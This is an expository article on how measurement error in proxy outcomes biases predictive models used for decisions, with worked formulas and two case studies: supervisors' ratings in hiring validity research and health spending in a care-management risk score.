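# Measurement error in proxy outcomes and the validity of predictive models used for human decisions

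## How error in a measured outcome reaches predictions and decisions

A proxy outcome is a recorded quantity that developers train a predictive model on because the outcome they care about is missing from their data. For example, a hospital might use patients' bills to predict who will be seriously ill next year, a court might use arrest records to predict who will offend again, and an employer might use supervisors' ratings of people it hired earlier to predict which applicants will do the job well. The *true outcome* is what the decision is about, such as illness or offending. *Measurement error* is the proxy outcome minus the true outcome or, for a yes-or-no outcome, a wrong label, as when a diabetic patient's file shows no diagnosis.

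Social scientists have long studied error in the variables that go into a model, but they have paid less attention to error in the outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) suggests this may be because they often assume that the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warned that health data measure neither inputs nor outcomes perfectly, and that algorithms built on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, so systematic error in the outcome a model learns from is usually called *label bias*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses it alongside selection bias, which means having data on the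 wrong people rather than the wrong outcome for the right people.

### Terms

A good enough test could establish some true outcomes, such as whether a person has diabetes. Others are *constructs*, abstract quantities like health need or job performance that researchers must infer from observable indicators. Statistical models represent a construct as a *latent variable*, which is estimated from observed variables. A *measurement model* is an explicit description of how the true outcome and any other factors produce the recorded proxy.

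Every predictive model used for decisions contains a measurement model, though usually an unwritten one. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide the building of such a tool into a measurement step, which specifies how the recorded data relate to the true outcome, and a prediction step, which fits a model to the result. A developer who trains directly on arrests is still making a measurement assumption, namely that arrest and offending are the same thing.

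A measure's reliability is easy to confuse with its construct validity. *Reliability* is the share of the measure's variance that is not random error. If two supervisors rate the same worker very differently, their ratings have low reliability. *Construct validity* is how well the measure reflects the construct it is meant to reflect. A billing system may record spending with almost no random error, but spending may still be a poor measure of how ill people are. Guerdan and colleagues compare low reliability to statistical variance and low validity to statistical bias. The analogy is rough but helpful, because more data reduce variance but not bias.

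A model is well *calibrated* when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Of the people it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Calibration depends on which outcome is used, so a model can be well calibrated for diagnoses but badly calibrated for disease.

### What a perfect model of the proxy learns

Write Y for the true outcome, Y' for the proxy and X for the features the model uses, such as age and medical history. E[Y|X] stands for the average of Y among people who share the same features, and it is the best prediction of Y from X in terms of squared error. A model trained on the proxy aims at E[Y'|X] instead. Since Y' equals Y plus the measurement error, Y' − Y, the averages add up too:

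E[Y'|X] = E[Y|X] + E[Y' − Y|X]

The first term on the right is the prediction the decision-maker wants. The second is the part of the error that the features predict. A model that learns the proxy perfectly predicts the sum of the two, and its output alone does not show how much comes from each. A larger dataset or a more flexible algorithm only brings the predictions closer to that sum.

How much harm this does depends on the second term. If the error is noise, S, that is independent of the features, then E[Y' − Y|X] equals E[S], which is the same for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use this step to show that extra features still help under this kind of noise. The predictions are unbiased if the noise averages zero. Otherwise, every prediction is off by the same amount, and the ranking of people doesn't change.

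Noise in the outcome still increases the amount of data needed. In a linear regression, the variance of an estimated coefficient is proportional to the variance that the features leave unexplained. If this unexplained variance is σ² for the true outcome and independent noise adds τ², the proxy requires (σ² + τ²)/σ² times as many people for the same precision, so the required sample doubles when τ² equals σ². Noise also makes a model look less accurate than it is, because no model can predict the noise and a test against noisy records counts it as prediction error. Psychologists have a standard correction for this unreliability, which they use heavily in research on hiring.

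If the average measurement error varies with the predictors X, predictions of the true outcome will be biased, and a larger sample won't remove the bias. The worst case for decisions is *differential error*, meaning error that depends on a person's characteristics even among people with the same true outcome. For example, two equally ill patients may have very different medical records if one lives near a clinic and the other lives far from any. But the average error can vary with X even without differential error. If records captured 80% of everyone's illness, the shortfall would be largest for the sickest people, so any feature that predicts illness would also predict the shortfall.

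### Yes/no outcomes

With yes/no outcomes, the error always depends on the true outcome, because people who have the condition can only be wrongly recorded as not having it, and people who don't can only be wrongly recorded as having it. Even if everyone is equally likely to be mislabelled, the error therefore also depends, through the true outcome, on whatever predicts that outcome.

Two probabilities describe the error. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the record shows a true case as a case, and *specificity* the probability that it shows a true non-case as a non-case. Recorded cases come from two sources, true cases that the record caught and non-cases that it wrongly flagged:

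recorded risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use this formula, written with false positive and false negative rates, and assume that the rates do not vary with people's features. Collecting the terms in true risk shows what follows from constant rates:

recorded risk = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true risk

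Recorded risk is a straight-line function of true risk. As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the line slopes upwards, so people with a higher true risk also have a higher recorded risk. (If they add up to exactly 1, the line is flat and the record carries no information.) Calibration is lost, however, because any error makes the slope less than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, a true risk of 2% becomes a recorded risk of 6.7%, while 80% becomes 73%. The two are equal only at one third; the record overstates risks below that point and understates risks above it.

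Measurement error can greatly shrink the differences in risk that a model predicts. In data on a care-management programme, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that the cost of care, used as a yes/no proxy for medical need, had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 38%. With those rates, the slope relating proxy risk to true risk is 0.25, so a gap of 20 percentage points in true risk would appear as a gap of 5 points in proxy risk. The error rates also differed between groups of patients. Among those enrolled in the programme, the false positive rate was 64% and the false negative rate was 13%.

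Whether lost calibration matters depends on the decision rule. A programme that has room for 500 people and takes the 500 highest scores uses only the ranking. *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, measures how well the model ranks people. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) showed that a developer can optimise AUC without knowing the error rates, provided they are constant. A rule with a fixed cut-off also depends on the level of predicted risk. In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.95, a clinic that refers everyone above a recorded risk of 15% is referring everyone above a true risk of about 12%. The clinic would need to know the error rates to correct the cut-off.

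Labels can be highly accurate overall and still produce misleading results. Suppose 5% of people have a condition and the record is right 90% of the time for both cases and non-cases. The recorded rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that statistical analyses using labels from human annotators or language models can be biased if they ignore label errors, even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

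Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let error rates differ from person to person. The formula stays the same, but each person has their own sensitivity and specificity, and so their own straight line from true to recorded risk. Recorded risk may therefore rank people differently from true risk. Menon and colleagues find that if each person's record is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, a cut-off at a risk of one half still sorts people correctly, even when some records are less accurate than others. At any other cut-off, the right threshold depends on the individual's error rate. They also find that the ranking is preserved if, roughly, errors are concentrated among borderline people and become rarer towards both ends of the risk scale. This pattern is plausible for an annotator struggling with hard cases,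 but much less so for a medical record that misses illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

### A referral decision with two groups

Suppose everyone in two groups of patients, A and B, has a 20% risk of some disease. The records contain no false positives, but they include 90% of the true cases in group A and only 60% in group B. A model learns the recorded risks perfectly, and the clinic refers anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

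| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the record | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Recorded risk, which the model learns | 18% | 12% |
| Referred at a 15% threshold | Yes | No |
| True risk at which referral would begin | 16.7% | 25% |

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are true cases. The clinic refers everyone in group A and no one in group B, so it misses all 200 cases in group B. The model underestimates the risk in both groups, but only group B's estimate falls below the referral threshold. A fairly small error in estimated risk can therefore determine whether a whole group is referred.

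The last row of the table also shows how recorded risk can rank patients in the wrong order when true risk varies within the groups. A patient in group B with a true risk of 24% has a recorded risk of 14.4%, while one in group A with a true risk of 17% has a recorded risk of 15.3%, so the clinic refers the patient in group A, whose true risk is lower.

If the sensitivities are known, dividing the risks by them corrects the error. For example, 18% divided by 0.9 and 12% divided by 0.6 both give 20%. Approximate sensitivities may be enough for ranking people, since overstating both by the same factor would shrink all the corrected risks in proportion without changing their order. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves a similar result for estimated labelling probabilities in data where only some of the positive cases are labelled. It also shows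 that errors in those estimates can do more damage when the probabilities are close to zero, so correction is least reliable for the people whom the records cover worst.

Summary measures of accuracy fall slowly as this sort of error increases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers took existing datasets and relabelled a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal risk scores, a logistic regression trained on the original labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases and on non-cases) of 0.67. Balanced accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 0.68, with a fifth of the group's positives flipped. It fell to 0.58 with four fifths flipped and to 0.55 when all were flipped.

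### Three results for linear regression

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out the same mechanism for linear regression, where every piece of it has a formula. Let β be the coefficients from regressing the true outcome Y on the features X. Then take the measurement error, Y' − Y, and regress it on the features and the true outcome together. Call the coefficients on the features α and the coefficient on the true outcome γ. (The paper's text defines the error the other way round, as true outcome minus proxy, but its proofs need proxy minus true outcome.)

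Here γ captures error that varies with the true outcome. Apart from its constant term, α captures differential error, which is error that varies with the features among people who have the same true outcome.

Proposition 1 gives the coefficients that a regression on the proxy arrives at, on average, in place of β:

(1 + γ)β + α

If α and γ are both zero, the proxy yields the right answer. If only γ is nonzero, every coefficient scales by the same factor, which distorts calibration but preserves the ranking as long as γ is above −1. This case corresponds to constant error rates for a yes/no outcome, where 1 + γ equals the slope found above, sensitivity + specificity − 1. A differential α changes the coefficients relative to one another and therefore changes the ranking.

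The distance between what the regression learns and what it should have learned is γβ + α, and the other two results build on it. Proposition 2 concerns the prediction error Y − Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction from the regression on the proxy:

E[(Y − Ŷ)ᵀX] = −(γβ + α)ᵀ E[XᵀX]

In words, the prediction errors correlate with the features, so the model goes wrong in a consistent direction for identifiable kinds of people. Proposition 3 puts a floor under the cost in accuracy. With MSE for the expected squared error in predicting the true outcome, added up over the people in the sample,

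MSE(trained on proxy) ≥ MSE(trained on true outcome) + (γβ + α)ᵀ E[XᵀX] (γβ + α)

For example, suppose a model's only feature, x, is a patient's distance from the nearest clinic, in standard deviations from the average, and an index of true illness rises by 2 points per unit of x. The record captures 80% of illness, so γ = −0.2. Among equally ill patients, the recorded value also falls by 1 point per unit of x, so α = −1. The regression on the proxy then has a slope of 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, but the true slope is 2. It underpredicts illness by 1.4 points for a patient who lives one standard deviation farther from a clinic than average. Across all patients, the systematic error adds 1.4², or 1.96, to the mean squared error.

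Proposition 3 is an inequality because its proof drops a further term, the error added by fitting the coefficients to a noisy outcome. If the noise has the same variance for everyone and is independent between people, this added error per person is the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the sample size. With two coefficients and a noise variance of 25, it is 0.5 for 100 patients and 0.005 for 10,000, while the 1.96 stays the same.

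Mikhaeil and colleagues use these results to argue for modelling the measurement process explicitly, and they build such models for diabetes diagnoses and arrests.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

The standard check on a predictive model is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest and compare the predictions with the outcomes in the part set aside. This guards well against a model that has memorised its training data, but it can't detect error in the measured outcome, because the records set aside came from the same process and contain the same error. A model gets the best possible score on such a test by predicting E[Y'|X], the expected measured outcome given the predictors, including its bias.

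The test can even favour the worse model. If groups A and B are equal in size, a model that uses each patient's group predicts the recorded risks of 18% and 12%, while a model with no information that distinguishes the groups predicts 15% for everyone. The first model does better against held-out records because it matches the recorded rates, while the second is off by 3 points in each group. Against the true risk of 20%, however, the first is off by 2 and 8 points, a mean squared error of 34, and the second is off by 5 points in both groups, a mean squared error of 25. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that leaving out a feature predicts the true outcome at least as well if, among people alike on the other features, the fuller model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with the true outcome. Even without the group feature, everyone's predicted risk in the example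 is still 5 points too low, and in real data other features often reveal the group anyway.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe this route to racial bias as harder to detect than others. The best-known case is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and three co-authors audited in 2019. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, as shown in the charts reproduced in Autor's *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025). A later audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), isolated the effect of the label by comparing two models of the same type with the same features, one trained on cost and the other on the number of chronic conditions. It judged both by the number of conditions. Changing the label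 alone moved the overall gap in error by 0.47 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35.

The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, can reveal the same weakness without any data. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be worrying about using it. Because the model's predictions are perfect, any remaining worry must be about something else, often measurement.

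Proxy data determine the sum E[Y'|X] but not how it divides into true outcome and error. Recorded risks of 18% and 12% are consistent with the example above, where the two groups have equal true risks and sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.6. They are also consistent with records that catch 90% of cases in both groups, if group B has a lower true risk of 13.3%. The clinic is neglecting group B under the first explanation, but under the second it is right to leave group B out, since 13.3% is below its threshold. Both explanations imply the same records, so no test on those records can distinguish them. The clinic would need other evidence, such as blood tests on a random sample of both groups.

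## Hiring: supervisors' ratings as the measure of job performance

Personnel psychologists encountered the problem of proxy outcomes decades before machine-learning researchers did. They judge a selection test by its *validity*, which is the correlation between its scores and a later measure of job performance, called the *criterion*. The criterion is usually a supervisor's rating, which makes it a proxy outcome for job performance.

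By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had run hundreds of validity studies. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), these studies gradually showed that researchers were taking much more care over the tests than over the criteria. This became known as the criterion problem. Austin and Villanova's *The Criterion Problem* (1992) reviewed 75 years of work on it.

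Two supervisors can rate the same worker, so researchers can estimate how much of a rating is noise. Most of the records that predictive models use lack this advantage.

### What ratings leave out and what they wrongly include

Psychologists distinguish two ways a criterion can fail to match the performance it stands for. *Criterion deficiency* means it leaves out something that matters, and *criterion contamination* means it includes something irrelevant. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts both terms from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor.

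A supervisor may see a nurse's paperwork but seldom see the nurse with patients. The supervisor's rating is deficient if it leaves out how well the nurse calms frightened people, and contaminated if it partly reflects how much the supervisor likes the nurse or how well staffed the ward is. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates both faults with training grades, a criterion whose weaknesses the US Defense Department had acknowledged.

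Both faults can distort a test's validity. If supervisors reward likeable people and a personality test picks out likeable people, the test will correlate more strongly with ratings than with performance. If ratings leave out how well nurses treat frightened patients, a test that identifies nurses who are good at this will seem less valid than it is. SIOP recommends using several criteria where possible, and notes that what is easy to measure is often less meaningful.

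### Correcting for random error

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for random error. Let X be a test score, Y true job performance and Y' the rating, and suppose that Y' = Y + E, where the error E is uncorrelated with both the test score and true performance. Adding E doesn't change the covariance with the test, so Cov(X, Y') = Cov(X, Y). But it does increase the spread of the ratings, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

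corr(X, Y') = Cov(X, Y) / (SD(X) × SD(Y')) = corr(X, Y) × SD(Y) / SD(Y')

The reliability of the rating, the share of its variance that is not random error, is Var(Y) / Var(Y'). Its square root is the last fraction above, so:

corr(X, Y) = corr(X, Y') / √reliability

The *correction for attenuation* divides the correlation between a test and the ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a test correlates 0.25 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.52, the corrected validity is 0.25 / 0.72, or 0.35. With a reliability of 0.60, it is 0.32. A researcher who assumes a lower reliability therefore gets a higher estimate of the test's validity.

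Spearman's original formula corrects for error in both variables. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that the formula assumes the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values. Researchers on hiring normally correct only for error in the criterion, because an employer has to use the test with its errors.

### Where the reliability figures come from

The usual way to estimate reliability is to have two supervisors rate the same workers. If their ratings are Y + E₁ and Y + E₂, with independent errors of equal variance, the ratings share only Y, so their correlation is Var(Y) / Var(Y'), which is the reliability.

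The figure of 0.52 comes from a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. They found that each rater's own ratings were more consistent than ratings from different raters, and warned that using self-consistency in the correction gives biased results. Newer estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that earlier studies had often compared a direct supervisor with someone who knew the work less well, such as a more senior manager. The average was 0.65 in 22 samples where both raters supervised the worker directly. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found 0.65 across 132 samples, but 0.57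 for managers and 0.68 for other staff, and they advise against applying one average to every job. At a reliability of 0.65, the observed 0.25 is corrected to only 0.31.

Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that agreement between raters doesn't measure reliability, because raters differ systematically as well as randomly. One supervisor may be consistently harsher than another, or see a different part of the job. They showed that the correlation between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this reasoning would rule out the standard measurement models for job ratings and for the field's other measures. Most researchers have sided with Schmidt and his colleagues, and correlations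 between raters remain the usual basis for the correction.

Still, a bias that supervisors share counts as reliability under this method. Suppose true performance makes up 40% of the variance in ratings, a shared bias unrelated to performance makes up 20%, and each supervisor's random error makes up the other 40%. Two supervisors' ratings will correlate at 0.60, because both contain the performance and the bias. The correction can then miss in either direction:

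| | Test unrelated to the bias | Test also correlated 0.40 with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with performance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Observed correlation with ratings | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| After correction, using 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The second column could describe an interview whose interviewers share the supervisors' prejudices. The interview's correlation with ratings would already overstate its correlation with performance, and the correction would increase the overstatement.

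A recent exchange shows that how well hiring tests appear to work depends on which part of a rating counts as performance. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do, and have for years*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) estimate that only 20–30% of the variance in ratings is due to the person rated. A test given before hiring can't predict the habits of a supervisor the applicant hasn't met, so they compare tests with a ceiling of about 25%. A test whose scores correlate 0.20 with ratings explains 4% of the total variance, but 16% of the predictable part. By the same measure, a combination of ability tests, structured interviews, personality scales and emotional intelligence, which explains 16.4% of the total variance, explains about two thirds of the predictable part.

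Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, responded that this ceiling is much too low. The 25% covers only what is common to ratings of every aspect of the job by supervisors, peers and subordinates alike. Two supervisors might agree that a worker is good at technical tasks but unhelpful to colleagues, and the 25% leaves out that kind of agreement. When they reanalysed the same data and included it, about 68% of the variance between workers was consistent across raters. The correlation of 0.20 then explains 6% of the predictable variance. Their objection to the 25% ceiling is convincing, but consistency across raters is not the same as performance. Foster and colleagues note that a prejudice shared by supervisors would add to the variance attributed to the person rated.

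### Range restriction

Employers have ratings only for the people they hired, much as hospitals have test results only for the patients they tested. If an employer hired people with high test scores, their scores vary less than those of all applicants. This is called *range restriction*, and it normally lowers the correlation between test scores and ratings.

If hiring depended only on the test, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation among all applicants and u the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Under the usual assumptions of a straight-line relationship and equal scatter around it, the correlation among those hired is:

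ru / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

When an employer hires the top half of applicants, u is about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants falls to 0.25 among those hired. A researcher who knows how widely the applicants' scores varied can reverse the formula to recover the 0.40.

Researchers often don't know how much hiring has restricted the range of test scores in their sample. In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test, and the researcher later compares the scores of those hired with their ratings. In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test. The employer hired them by some other method, perhaps an interview, so the range of their scores is restricted only to the extent that the test correlates with that method.

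Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated that this indirect effect is usually small. If an employer used the old method to hire the top 30% of applicants, and that method correlates at 0.5 with the new test, the standard deviation of test scores falls only from 1 to 0.90. A correlation of 0.5 is about the highest they could find between different selection methods.

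Range restriction also matters for a model trained on hired workers' ratings. If the employer chose people using only features that the model also uses, hired workers remain representative of applicants with the same features. But suppose the employer hired people with weak qualifications only when they impressed the interviewer, and kept no record of the interview. The weakly qualified people in the data would then be unusually good, and the model would predict ratings that are too high for other applicants with the same qualifications. Formulas that correct a correlation for range restriction do not correct these predictions.

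### The dispute over validity

Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998) was for more than two decades the standard summary of how well selection methods work. It estimated the validity of 19 methods, correcting for both unreliable ratings and range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter argued that a method's economic value to an employer is directly proportional to its validity.

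Sackett and colleagues concluded that many of the estimates were too high. Earlier researchers had typically measured range restriction in the few predictive studies that reported it, then applied the same correction to every study, including the concurrent ones. In one European meta-analysis of ability tests, 78% of the studies were of current employees, yet the two corrections together raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they had no trustworthy information about applicants, and they used a reliability of 0.60 unless a meta-analysis had a suitable estimate from its own studies.

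| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

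(Biodata are questionnaires about a person's background and past behaviour. Empirical keying means scoring the answers by how well they predicted the criterion in earlier data.)

Some changes reflect newer studies as well as different corrections, and validity varies a good deal around the averages. For structured interviews, the estimated standard deviation of validity across settings is 0.19. The figure for integrity tests is the average of estimates from two meta-analyses, 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained the gap between them.

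Cognitive ability tests have attracted the most argument. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for a rating reliability of 0.60 raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The range restriction correction assumed that the standard deviation of workers' scores was 67% of the applicants'. The original analysis had no applicant data, so it pooled workers from many jobs to stand in for applicants. Yet about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning they tested people already in the job, as were 94% of a later set of 264 similar studies.

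Critics responded quickly. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected for range restriction and described settings in which it would be substantial. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that the revision relied on calculations rather than real-world data on how restricted scores are in concurrent studies. Another commentary, *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, pointed out that pooling jobs of different complexity also lowered the estimate for ability tests. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argued that the lower figure leads to several paradoxes.

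In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and his co-authors supported correction whenever the necessary information exists. They maintained that the settings their critics described are uncommon, and that leaving out a small correction understates validity only modestly. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) found that researchers had also overcorrected by comparing workers with the national population instead of recent local applicants. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) continued the argument, supporting the ongoing use of ability tests in hiring and admissions.

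The critics are right that missing information about applicants doesn't mean there was no range restriction, so 0.31 is probably somewhat low for ability tests. But raising it back to 0.51 would require extreme assumptions. With a reliability of 0.52 and the largest amount of indirect restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible on average, the estimate rises only to 0.36. Their calculations reach even 0.50 only if employers hired the top 1% of applicants on a measure that correlates 0.9 with the ability test.

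Both sides of the dispute estimate how well tests predict supervisors' ratings after removing the noise in those ratings. If the ratings omit parts of job performance or reflect things other than performance, settling the dispute would not show how well the tests predict performance.

### What the corrections leave unchanged

Correcting a test's validity from 0.25 to 0.32 changes what a researcher believes about the test, but not any applicant's score or rank. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker notes as a limit of the method that it improves neither the measures nor their predictive power.

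Better measurement can improve predictions. If one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.60, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of 0.75, as long as their errors are independent. The observed correlation of 0.25 should then rise to 0.28. A model trained on the averages would also need data on fewer workers to reach the same precision.

Adding raters does not remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose two groups of workers perform equally well, but supervisors rate group B half a point lower on a five-point scale. Averaging the ratings of ten supervisors leaves the half-point gap in place. A model trained on these ratings, with features that reveal group membership, will predict lower ratings for applicants from group B. Dividing the model's validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability raises the validity figure but leaves the predictions just as biased.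 To detect the bias, the employer needs evidence other than the ratings, such as work samples that assessors score without knowing who produced them.

### AI hiring tools

Empirically keyed biodata are an early, simple version of a model trained on a recorded outcome. Biodata questionnaires can instead be scored by a theory of what the job requires. Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of theory-based scoring at 0.22, compared with 0.38 for empirical keying. The gap persisted in 18 studies that applied both methods to the same questions.

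This is good evidence that training on ratings helps to predict ratings, but weaker evidence that it helps to predict performance, because empirical keying also gives credit for any answer that correlates with the supervisors' biases. The same caution applies to an AI tool that learns from résumés or recorded interviews, since a more flexible model can find more of the patterns that predict favouritism as well as more of those that predict performance.

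The choice of outcome therefore matters a great deal. A developer might train a tool to predict ratings, sales, length of service or which applicants recruiters chose in the past. Sales figures don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but they partly reflect the territory the employer assigned. Length of service doesn't measure how well people worked. Recruiters' choices are an even less direct measure of performance, because recruiters made them before the applicants had done the job. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would select the same people as the recruiters, including anyone they favoured out of prejudice.

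Newer tools may also make range restriction more severe. Sackett and colleagues expect more studies to compare a new technology with a close relative already in use, such as a game-based ability test with a conventional one. If the old and new tests correlate at 0.9 and the employer hired the top 30% of applicants on the old one, the standard deviation of new-test scores among those hired is 0.63 of that among all applicants, compared with 0.90 when the correlation is 0.5. With the higher correlation, an uncorrected estimate would considerably understate the new test's validity. An employer can avoid much of the guesswork in correcting for range restriction by keeping every applicant's scores.

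## Care management: health spending as the measure of health need

Unlike a supervisor's rating, spending on a patient's care contains little random error. But it measures the care people receive, and two equally ill people can receive very different amounts.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examine a commercial risk score that uses future spending as a proxy for health need. Outside researchers usually see only such an algorithm's outputs, but Obermeyer's team also had its inputs, knew which outcome the developer had chosen for it to predict, and could link the scores to patients' medical records.

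### The programme and its risk score

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra primary care appointments and more attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who should get them. According to industry estimates from the time, such scores covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

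Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients it would help most. Nobody can observe a patient's benefit directly, because it depends on how the patient would fare both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest health needs will benefit most. Developers then use the coming year's medical costs as the measure of need.

The algorithm calculates its score from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

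The researchers followed 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, for a total of 100,009 patient-years (one patient-year is one person's data for one calendar year). All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the differences between the groups.

### Equal costs, unequal health

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar health costs, the outcome the developer had chosen to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor comparing predictions with costs would have found gaps of only 3–4%.

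The gap in health was much larger. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and vital signs showed the same pattern, which matters because a count of diagnoses could mislead if doctors diagnose one group more readily than the other. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier research that a difference of this size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

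Spending explains how both findings can be true. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. Black patients also had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery.

Black patients in the sample cost 12% more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Comparing average costs alone would have missed the lower spending on Black patients relative to their number of chronic conditions.

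Suppose that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients. Black patients will then have, on average, 0.6 more conditions than White patients with the same costs. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give both groups the same score, even though the Black patients are sicker. This is differential error, and better cost predictions cannot remove it.

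The algorithm's inputs excluded race, but its predictions still reflected the racial difference in spending. If the algorithm had used only measures of illness, equally ill patients would have had equal scores, and Black patients would have cost less than White patients with the same score. But they cost slightly more. The difference evidently entered the predictions through the other inputs, which include past costs.

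Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the difference in spending. Patients with little money may struggle to travel to appointments or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, the patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. The hospital's data don't show how much each reason contributes.

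### How the error changed enrolment

The researchers simulated automatic enrolment with the two groups equally healthy at the threshold. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%, so about 29% of the places went from White patients to Black patients.

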